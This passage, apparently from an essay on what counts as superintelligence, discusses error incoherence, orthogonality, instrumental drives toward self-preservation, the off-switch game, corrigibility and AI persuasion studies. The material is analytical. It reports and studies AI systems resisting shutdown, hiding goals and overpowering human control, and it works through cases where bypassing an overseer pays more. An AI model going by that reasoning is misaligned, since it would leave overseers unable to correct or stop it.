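A system with a stable goal of its own should fail in a consistent way, because its mistakes would all serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study models' errors. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts, bias and variance. Bias is the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, like a clock that always runs ten minutes fast. Variance is the part that changes, like a clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. They then calculated

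error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance).

A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 10 to 3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between short and long attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Within one family, larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest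 questions, their errors were as incoherent or more so, although that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue the wrong goal steadily. This fits poorly with Mazeika and colleagues' picture of larger models as increasingly consistent maximisers, but the two groups measured different things. A model could rank events consistently and still make scattered mistakes in a long programming job. Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they don't think training had taught the models the wrong goal for those tasks. They worry that if it had, bias would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models improve.

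A very capable model with a consistent hidden goal might also show few errors of any kind. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, since behaving well can help a system reach some other goal. It also calls the current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI limited and often anecdotal.

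### Whether intelligence brings goals with it

In Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are separate, so an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things, which a system can have whatever its goals. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't have justice as a goal because it couldn't represent the concept, and a highly intelligent system that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

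If the thesis is right, you can't judge a system's intelligence by its goals. Suppose two models have the same abilities, but one starts a campaign against waste while the other waits for instructions. The first may be more interesting and more alarming, but it isn't more intelligent. Three-year-olds and cats form their own goals all day, so it would be odd if that ability were what separated the hypothetical model from superintelligence.

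The thesis is about which goals an intelligent system could have, so it doesn't show that one could have no final goals. The case for that rests on the oracle, which answers every question superbly without having any particular goal. An opponent can say that an oracle must at least have the goal of answering well. If so, the hypothetical model also has a final goal, and the objection that it lacks one fails.

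The best reply, which extends the point about the leaking kettle, is that deciding which problems are worth solving is part of intelligence. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems that influenced mathematics for much of the following century, and choosing them took as much insight as solving some of them. A mathematician who could prove anything on request but never found a question interesting would lack that part of intelligence. This helps explain why some researchers want a superintelligence to keep making discoveries indefinitely.

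Choosing problems is also a task, and if a mathematician asked the hypothetical model for a list of problems, it would draw up a better one than Hilbert's. In doing so, it would be choosing sub-goals for the aim of advancing mathematics. The argument that forming its own goals would add something is stronger if it is about final goals. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", and a being that spent eternity counting sand would seem to lack wisdom, however well it planned the counting.

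Suppose that some final goals really are better than others and that seeing this takes intelligence. The hypothetical model would see it more clearly than any person, because "what is worth doing with a life?" is a question in text. Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge something to be worth doing without feeling some motivation to do it. If they are right, the model's judgement would already give it goals of its own, and the orthogonality thesis would be wrong about systems with judgement that good. If they are wrong, the model could judge well and remain unmoved, but it would lack motivation rather than insight. It would be equally intelligent in both cases. A critic could still deny that the model sincerely judges anything, but that is the older doubt about whether good output is evidence of a mind.

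### How goal-directed a very capable system has to be

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions the common assumption in arguments about AI risk that very capable AI will be strongly goal-directed. The most strongly goal-directed agent would be a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single set of preferences. Grace points out that nothing could do the calculations this requires, so all real agents, including people, fall short of it.

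Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat, followed by one that also controls the windows. Near the far end is a system so intent on keeping a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit that it renovates the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire. A system could be quite useful without being far along this spectrum. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move when in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

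According to a standard argument, such systems will become more coherent, because an agent whose preferences go in a circle can lose out and so has a reason to fix them. Grace replies that the fixes may not work. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, and prefer oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices the inconsistency and decides to value oranges the same as pears, its preferences still go in a circle. She adds that customers may not want maximisers anyway, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

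The hypothetical model can't be near the thermostat's end. Grace accepts that a bundle of fixed rules wouldn't find new routes to its goal or pursue it reliably in unfamiliar circumstances, so a person would beat it whenever something unexpected happened. In week six of the launch, when the factory is late, the model has to look for solutions that nobody listed in advance. But its description doesn't require it to be near the other end. It could pursue each job as inventively as the best human would, within the limits its customer set, without any aim connecting one job to the next.

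## What resisting shutdown would add

A machine that stops whenever someone presses a button can seem too obedient to be superintelligent. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL seems most like a mind when it turns on its crew to save itself. If resisting shutdown is a sign of intelligence, the hypothetical model might have to resist to qualify as superintelligent. But resistance might instead result from having certain goals, or show how dangerous a machine is, in which case a machine could be superintelligent without it.

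The model has much of the skill needed to resist shutdown, since it could find more gaps in the written plans for an emergency shutdown than the best human inspector. It might still have no tendency to use that skill to keep itself running.

### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2009) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls such tendencies "drives" and says advanced AI systems will have them "unless explicitly counteracted". That is a large exception, because it allows designers to build a system without them.

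Bostrom's more careful version of the argument is that an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal by surviving, so survival is a useful sub-goal. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

He also points out that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to protect any particular copy. It has more reason to protect its goals, since a copy with different goals would not pursue the current ones. Calm acceptance of shutdown is therefore hard to interpret, because an agent might let someone delete it out of respect for their decision or because an identical copy is running elsewhere.

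The AI researcher Stuart Russell sums up the argument by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he describes a small mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no emotions or survival instinct.

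Russell's example also shows that resisting shutdown can require very little intelligence. The robot can only fetch coffee and press a button, and an ordinary laptop could solve a problem that small almost instantly.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Like Bostrom, they think intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one, and AI systems didn't evolve that way. Their example is the orangutan, which is among the most intelligent animals but lives a largely solitary life, and the females don't seek dominance.

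LeCun thinks AI will surpass humans in every domain and still remain subservient, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 he said again that superintelligence will come, though not from language models, and that the human desire to dominate comes from being social animals, as ThePrint reported in *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). So for him a system that never resisted its owners could be superintelligent.

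The point about evolution doesn't answer Russell, whose robot needs no survival instinct. In the online debate, LeCun did address the coffee example, arguing among other things that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This fits Bostrom's version of the argument, which applies only to goals that extend into the future. By the same reasoning, the hypothetical model would have a reason to keep running for four months if it was managing the kettle launch, but hardly any if it was translating one contract.

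LeCun's other main reply is that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Russell answered that Facebook had for years told its software to maximise clicks, and later had to change the goal because it was wrong. Facebook's engineers weren't stupid, so it seems optimistic to assume that every developer will get the goal right the first time. LeCun and Russell disagree here about developers, but neither thinks a machine starts resisting shutdown simply because it is intelligent.

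The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that even having goals favours survival as generally as Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. He then imagines an agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and finds no general bias towards self-preservation. He does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which will sometimes favour survival.

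Nobody picks an AI system's goals at random, though. A company that wants a model to run long projects will train it to finish them, and staying switched on usually helps with that. Gallow's result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that any intelligent agent would resist shutdown than against worries about the agents companies are likely to build. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* that Yoshua Bengio still worries about machines with their own "preservation goals".

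### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch alone. The robot wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the model running the kettle launch is considering an earlier launch date. It thinks that there is a 90% chance that this would earn the company £10,000 and a 10% chance that it would lose £20,000. In thousands of pounds, acting at once is worth

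0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

Switching itself off is worth nothing. If the marketing director always knows whether the change is a good idea, she will let it go ahead when it is and switch the model off when it isn't. Waiting for her is then worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The extra 2 is the loss she prevents. A model whose only goal is the company's profit therefore does better by letting her switch it off, even though it is fairly confident it is right.

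Now suppose that the director judges correctly with probability *r*. She approves a good change with probability *r* and mistakenly approves a bad one with probability 1 − *r*, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10*r* − 0.1 × 20(1 − *r*) = 11*r* − 2.

This is more than 7 only if *r* is greater than 9/11, or about 0.82. If the director is less reliable than that, the model would earn the company more by going ahead without her.

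Resisting shutdown can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to include a big red off switch that the toddler could press.

The model has the same ability in every row of the table, and only what it wants and believes changes. The values are in thousands of pounds, except in the fourth row, where the model doesn't care about money.

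| What the model wants | What it believes | Acting at once | Waiting for the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| profit for the company | the change is 90% likely to help, and she is always right | 7 | 9 |
| profit for the company | the change is 90% likely to help, and she is right 70% of the time | 7 | 5.7 |
| profit, plus 2 for leaving the decision to her | the same as in the row above | 7 | 7.7 |
| 10 for going ahead, whatever the result | the change is 90% likely to help, and she is always right | 10 | 9 |
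| profit for the company | the change is certain to help, and she is right 95% of the time | 10 | 9.5 |

Whether the model accepts shutdown depends on its goals and beliefs. The last row shows why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want machines to be uncertain about what people want. A model that is certain it is right gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the director might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that a robot with a fallible overseer will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

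Ability still matters indirectly, because it affects a model's beliefs. The hypothetical model forecasts sales better than the director, and its beliefs may reflect this, which would be a reason not to wait. But she may have information that it lacks, such as how much risk the owner will tolerate. The game doesn't guarantee that a very able model would defer to people, and it gives no reason to think that refusing to defer would make the model more intelligent.

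The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving a machine that goal is a difficult unsolved problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot can learn about its goal only from what the person does with the switch. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

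### Resistance without intelligence, and intelligence without resistance

Resisting shutdown would not be enough to make a program superintelligent. Some computer viruses resist removal quite effectively by hiding copies of themselves and reinstalling them when someone deletes the original. A program of a few thousand lines could do this without being able to hold a conversation or add up a column of figures.

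Researchers are also trying to design very capable systems that accept correction, which they call "corrigible". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures and ensures that people can still correct it as it changes.

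None of these conditions limits how well the agent can translate, prove theorems or plan a launch. A brilliant manager who stops work when the owner cancels the project is still brilliant. If the company switched off the hypothetical model in week nine, the model wouldn't finish the launch, but a human manager dismissed that week wouldn't finish it either.

Thorstad compares accepting shutdown to a dog dropping something it has found in the street. The dog would rather eat what it found, but prefers to drop it when its owner says "drop it". An agent could similarly prefer to keep working in general and prefer to stop when someone asks. The request also gives the agent information, since a person who urgently wants it to stop may have noticed a danger that it missed.

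It is much less clear that anyone knows how to build a corrigible agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all of Soares's conditions in every situation. It proposes giving an agent several separate rewards, with those for safety always ranked first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human power to override an AI system is an obstacle to almost any goal the system might have, but accepts that corrigible agents are the strongest objection to this argument.

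The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter time and running for longer. It would do its best with whatever time it had, without trying to get more. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent less useful, because good work sometimes requires more time. If the budget for running the model were due to run out in week ten unless someone asked the company to extend it, a good marketing director would ask. If Thorstad is right, Thornley's agent wouldn't ask, and might do worse than the director at the launch. The hypothetical model therefore probably couldn't have this design, though it could still stop whenever the company told it to.

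In recent tests, some leading models have avoided shutdown in the middle of a task. Researchers disagree about whether this shows self-preservation or only a conflict between the instruction to finish and the instruction to stop. Thorstad considers the evidence for self-preservation weak, partly because clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the behaviour. Clearer instructions don't change how able a model is, so their effect is also a reason not to treat resistance as a measure of ability.

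### Whether people could stop it

Safety researchers are often less concerned with whether a system would resist shutdown than with whether it would succeed. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell (2016) mocks people who say we can just switch off superintelligent machines, because they assume the machines wouldn't anticipate this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that switching off an advanced AI system might be no easier than beating AlphaGo at Go.

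Anyone can beat AlphaGo by unplugging it, because its skill covers only moves on the board. The hypothetical model's skill covers much more, including persuasion, negotiation and planning, so a person trying to outwit it in an exchange of messages would probably lose. But people could stop it without arguing with it, by cutting the power to the building. LeCun similarly says that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. He adds that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing resources, but that claim is much less certain.

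To overcome human opposition, a system might also have to defeat governments, armies and electricity companies working together. One copy of a model that narrowly beats the best individual at each task might not be able to do that.

A system can be hard to stop for reasons other than its intelligence. Russell says in the online debate that Facebook's platform isn't very smart but is extremely powerful, because it reaches billions of people for hours every day. He thinks we can't switch it off because it belongs to a corporation that exists to make a profit. An old payment system that a country's banks depend on could be just as hard to turn off, even though it has no goals and does nothing to resist shutdown.

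A system can have a tendency to resist shutdown without the ability to prevent it, or the ability without the tendency, and neither is the same as intelligence. A computer virus resists removal, but antivirus software usually defeats it. A corrigible system far more capable than people might be able to defeat any opposition and still stop when someone asked it to.

The ability to resist shutdown successfully is nevertheless a sensible threshold for safety. Suppose a company wrongly believes its model is corrigible. If people can still stop the model, the company can switch it off and retrain it, but otherwise nobody may be able to correct the mistake. Some legal definitions of superintelligence mention loss of control, probably for this reason. A regulator could reasonably impose strict rules on a system with this ability without first settling whether it is superintelligent.

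## What making friends would add

People said that no machine could be a friend well before any computer could hold a conversation. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) lists objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included being kind or friendly, having a sense of humour, falling in love, making someone fall in love with the machine, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

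Turing replied that people usually gave no reasons for these claims. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines had to be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream, but he thought a machine's inability to enjoy such things mattered because it makes it harder for a person to be friendly with it in the usual way. He compared this with friendliness between two men of the same race, which suggests that he overestimated how alike friends need to be. He also suspected that many objections about what machines can't do were really about consciousness. If someone explains how a machine could be friendly, the critic will feel that the method is too mechanical to count,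 however well the machine behaves.

Turing's list separates falling in love from making someone fall in love, and a charming machine might manage only the second. Saying that the hypothetical model can make friends could similarly mean that it is better than people at the skills friends use, that people feel befriended by it, or that it really is their friend.

### Social skill

The hypothetical model has superhuman social skill by definition, at least in text, sound and video, because its tasks include social ones such as comforting someone over the phone. That covers most of the social skills in Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence. Existing models already do surprisingly well at such tasks, which makes it more plausible that a machine could fit this description.

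In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Each model took each test ten times.

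| What the test measures | Models' average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| working out what someone feels | 78% | 60% |
| recognising two mixed or successive emotions | 85% | 67% |
| handling one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| choosing what someone in a bad situation should do | 78% | 52% |
| responding to someone else's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The human scores came from earlier samples of 112 to 200 people, many of them undergraduates, so they don't show what the best human could do. The two best models scored more than two standard deviations above the human average, a level that about one person in 44 reaches if scores follow a bell curve. The models might also have seen the questions during training. Schlegel and colleagues didn't rule this out, but they had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Across 467 people, the new versions were about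 as difficult as the originals, which would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised answers.

Choosing a good response from a list is easier than saying the right thing to someone who disagrees with you. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested live conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the main experiments, people rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader shifted their ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

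| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| professional canvassers | a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| roughly the top tenth in a persuasion tournament | three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| elite debaters, including four world champions | about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
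| AI | a prompt | about 13 |

This is a much stronger comparison group than undergraduates. The experts could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say. The debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims then fell from 37 per conversation to about 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality. Still, matching some of the world's best debaters at their own pace is impressive.

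These results may not carry over to other kinds of persuasion. The people in each conversation were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than their experts. The effects had also faded five to ten months later, when the AI's average shift was down from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

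Persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say they think. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity.

But persuading someone is quite different from being a good friend to them. The inaccurate claims in these conversations were about as persuasive as the accurate ones, and people could rarely tell which were which, so a persuader can succeed without being honest. Persuasion may not require much knowledge of the other person either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which tailoring messages to someone's psychological profile made the messages significantly more persuasive, and another that found only small effects.

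### Feeling close to a machine

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured closeness more directly. In a shortened version of an exercise designed to make strangers feel close, 492 German university students answered eight questions in writing and read their partner's answer after each one. Some got small-talk questions and others got personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship. At the end, they showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

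Instead of talking to live partners, half the students read answers that six real students had written earlier in a laboratory. The other half read answers from six fictional students made up by PaLM 2, an old Google model. After personal questions, participants who were told that their partner was human felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. After small talk they felt slightly closer to the real students, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

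The AI's characters revealed more about themselves than the real students did, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because the listener might react badly or misuse what they say, a risk that doesn't deter an AI. The AI could also invent whatever memory best suited the question, since its characters were fictional, whereas the real students presumably had to describe their own memories.

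People who were told they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner, with an average closeness of 3.72, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. Each group had equal numbers of human and AI partners. Those told they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter answers, but they still felt closer at the end of the exercise than at the start.

If a grieving person finds the same words less comforting when they are labeled as a machine's, a model that is honest about being an AI has to find better words than a human friend would. Her comfort depends partly on who is speaking, just as readers treasure the bereaved father's poem because of who wrote it. The model can still comfort her better than a friend if its words are good enough, but in some cases no words may be good enough.

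The experiment can't show that AI is better than people at making friends, because it lasted about 15 minutes and included only six human partners, who had no particular reason to try. Kleinert and colleagues point out that nobody knows yet whether relationships with AI can last, or whether they bring the long-term health benefits that human friendships do.

People can also become attached to machines with almost no social skill. In a 2017 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher describes Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot destroyed in Iraq. The soldiers who had worked with it gave it a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. They felt that it had a personality, and it had saved their lives, but nobody would call it intelligent. A feeling of friendship is therefore poor evidence that a machine is intelligent, and it isn't clear how often people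 who have this feeling believe the machine is really their friend. In a thesis on relationships with robots, Hornsby calls people delusional if they hold a certain kind of belief that a robot is their friend, and distinguishes them from people who only imagine the friendship as part of a game.

### Whether the model would be a friend

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends wish each other well and know that they do. Loving wine isn't friendship, because wine can't wish the drinker well, and he hopes it keeps only so that he can drink it. Aristotle divided friendships into those based on usefulness, pleasure and good character. Weijers and Munn (2022) explain in *Human-AI friendship* that many philosophers think only friendships based on character are genuine.

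Danaher lists four conditions that philosophers often set for this best kind of friendship. The friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, see each other as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say a robot can't meet these conditions because it has no inner life to share, its manufacturer designed it to look as if it cared, people will never feel that they are its equals, and it can do only a few things.

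The hypothetical model would do much better than Boomer on variety, since it could discuss a novel, a divorce or a tax return. But someone whose companion beats her at everything they do together, including telling jokes, may struggle to see the two of them as equals. If Danaher's equality condition is right, a model that surpasses humans on every task is less likely to be a friend than one that is about as good as they are, so it would be odd to demand friendship as proof of superintelligence.

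Danaher's boldest reply to the critics is that we can't see into a human friend's mind either. We can only go by how people behave, so a robot that behaved just as a good friend does could be a friend in Aristotle's best sense. He defended robot friendship again in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

He is right that behaviour is the evidence we have, but it doesn't follow that friendship consists of behaviour. Suppose a man befriends a rich widow for her money, treats her perfectly for ten years and dies before he can steal any of it. If her family then found his plans in a diary, they would conclude that he had never been her friend.

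Behaviour is also weaker evidence of goodwill in a model than in a person. We take a kind letter as a sign of kindness partly because we know what usually leads people like us to write one. A company can train a model to write kind letters because they keep customers, and the letters would look the same whether or not the model cared about anyone.

Danaher's more modest reply is that friendships based on usefulness or pleasure are valuable too and don't need to be mutual. He adds that robots could improve friendships between people. An elderly woman who relies on her daughter for everything may find it easier to be friends with her if a robot does some of the caring.

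Elder (2016) is more worried about people mistaking a machine for something it isn't, and advises designers to avoid "manufacturing false friends" until robots are capable of real friendship. One suggestion is to build robots unlikely to fool anyone, such as Paro, a robot seal, since people rarely meet seals. But according to Weijers and Munn, Elder accepts that an android like Data from Star Trek, who can value things, could be a genuine friend.

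Weijers and Munn reject the idea that friends must have particular feelings. They imagine two people, Shelly and Sam, who have an equally strong desire for their friend Charlie to succeed. Shelly is very emotional and feels great joy when he does. Sam feels much less, but isn't a worse friend. They argue that feelings are only a sign of what matters, which is that both sides have good intentions towards each other and that most of their interactions are rewarding. They conclude that real friendships between people and AI are already possible.

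This makes friendship with a machine much easier, but the machine still needs good intentions. Suppose the kettle company has the hypothetical model chat every evening with a lonely customer so that he will buy more appliances. A charity has another copy do the same to help him become less lonely. The conversations might be identical for months. Only the charity's copy seems to have good intentions towards him, and the two copies differ in their aims, not their capabilities.

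The charity gave its copy this aim, but that doesn't matter much, since parents don't generally choose to love their children either. A more serious problem is that the copy might care about the customer only while doing that job. If the charity's funding ended and the kettle company hired the same copy the next day, it might start selling him toasters. People would probably say the same about it as about the man with the diary.

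*It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* defends the compromise that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. That may well be the best description of how people use the word. On this view, a machine doesn't need to be very intelligent to be a friend to some extent.

### A task or a relationship

Much of what friends do consists of tasks, such as listening, remembering what a friend said last month, giving advice and cheering each other up. The hypothetical model would do these better than any human, but it couldn't do tasks that need a body, such as bringing a friend soup or holding her hand.

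Being the widow's friend isn't a task in the same sense, because no output settles whether someone has succeeded. A judge who read every message she received would give the man full marks for warmth and tact, but that wouldn't show he was her friend. Friendship also depends on who the friends are, so it is more like being someone's sister than like translating a contract. A woman doesn't replace her oldest friend when she meets someone who gives better advice, and it would make no sense to say that a stranger was better at being her oldest friend.

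A model could surpass humans on every text, audio and visual task without having any friends, and the lack of friends wouldn't make it less intelligent. Isaac Newton had few close friends, and dogs make excellent friends despite being much less intelligent than people.

Relationships do affect how well people do at tasks, though. A buyer at one of the shops might forgive the kettle company for a late delivery because she has known the marketing director for fifteen years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. But a human newcomer wouldn't have that relationship either, so a fair comparison would give the model and the director the same history with the buyer, or none. After the same fifteen years, the hypothetical model would have to have kept the buyer's trust at least as well as the director had. It might not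 need to care about her to do this, but it would need to be reliable, because buyers notice broken promises.

### Intelligence as something people have together

Some critics think the social side of intelligence goes much deeper than friendship. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Even the best scientists depend on a shared language, shared methods and what earlier generations learned. They say AI systems don't cooperate, form social bonds or take part in shared moral reasoning, so treating AI and humans as competing on the same terms is a category error.

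Part of this argument is that groups achieve more than individuals, which the definition by Genewein and colleagues already covers. The other part is that intelligence requires taking part in a community. But a recluse with a good library can draw on a community's knowledge while barely taking part in it, and a model that learned from human writing has drawn on the same knowledge.

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also point out that about 80% of online content is in just ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. This does count against existing models, because a conversation in a language with almost no written records is an audio task, and its speakers would easily outperform these models. The hypothetical model would have to outperform those speakers.

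Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a more exact argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They object that researchers usually build AI as if the world didn't react to it, though they don't claim that AI will stop improving at tasks. Engineers train a model on a fixed collection of data, test it on fixed questions and treat other people as a fixed part of its environment. Taken to its limit, this approach would produce what Trivedi and colleagues call a solipsistic superintelligence, which could predict everything except how others would respond to its presence.

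In the standard mathematics of decision-making, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*. It doesn't depend on the system's policy π, its general way of choosing actions. But once other people notice the policy and adapt to it, the probability changes with the policy and is written *P*_π(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). The system can then perform much worse in use than it did on past data.

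Suppose the kettle company and a rival each sell 1,000 kettles a month at £40, and each kettle costs £25 to make. In the past, a company that cut its price to £35 sold 1,800.

| What happens | Kettles sold | Profit per kettle | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| both companies charge £40 | 1,000 each | £15 | £15,000 each |
| one company cuts its price and the other doesn't react | 1,800 for the one that cut | £10 | £18,000 for the one that cut |
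| the rival matches the cut | 1,100 each | £10 | £11,000 each |

A system that relies on the past data will cut the price, predicting a gain of £3,000 a month. If the rival responds, the cut will lose £4,000 instead. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it. The price cut is good for shoppers, and they accept that competition can be part of a cooperative society. But they describe other cases that help nobody, such as competing reservation systems that make false bookings to secure tables, leaving restaurants half empty when they appear fully booked.

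The hypothetical model isn't a solipsistic superintelligence, because to surpass humans on every task, it has to anticipate how others will react to it at least as well as the best human does. Setting prices, for example, is a text task. An experienced marketing director would expect a rival to match a price cut, so a system that overlooked this would do worse than she would. Legg and Hutter's formula covers such tasks too, because its environments can contain other agents.

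Trivedi and colleagues would probably answer that this misses their main point. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, and they deny that it is a task for one system to solve. An arrangement lasts only while the people in it accept it as legitimate, so even a perfect negotiator can't bring one about alone. Several systems can also each do their job flawlessly and together produce a result nobody wanted.

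This seems right, but it describes a limit on what any single agent can achieve, however intelligent. Good drivers cause traffic jams when too many of them choose the same road, and we don't conclude that they drive badly. We judge a diplomat by how well she does with the governments she has to deal with, and we don't call her stupid if one of them refuses to sign an agreement. We could reasonably judge the hypothetical model the same way, by whether it did better than the best diplomat would in the same position.

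## How the choice of threshold changes forecasts and laws

A forecasting site has to decide which machine would settle a question, and a court has to decide which machines a ban covers. Forecasters and legislators therefore can't leave borderline cases undecided, as a philosopher can, and the thresholds they have chosen differ a great deal.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Two questions on the online forecasting platform Metaculus are about how many months will pass after "weak AGI", a fairly low bar made up of tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass, such as a Turing test. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), Matthew Barnett asked how long it would then take for someone to create the first superintelligent oracle. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the user casens asked the same about the first superintelligent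 AI.

The superintelligent AI has to do any task that humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in that field. Examples include writing professional software, making discoveries worthy of a 2021 Nobel Prize and giving psychotherapy, but also serving food and competing at the top level of a physical sport. The AI may design other systems to do some of this, such as one robot for football and another for brain surgery. It doesn't need to have every skill already, as long as it could learn or invent the ability to do any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and resources similar to those of other AIs of its time.

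Equalling the best human is enough here. The hypothetical model already meets the standard for software, therapy and the thinking behind a scientific discovery, but it might not for football. It would design a better robot than any engineer could. However, engineers have never designed a robot that could play for a top club, so surpassing them doesn't guarantee success, let alone within a week.

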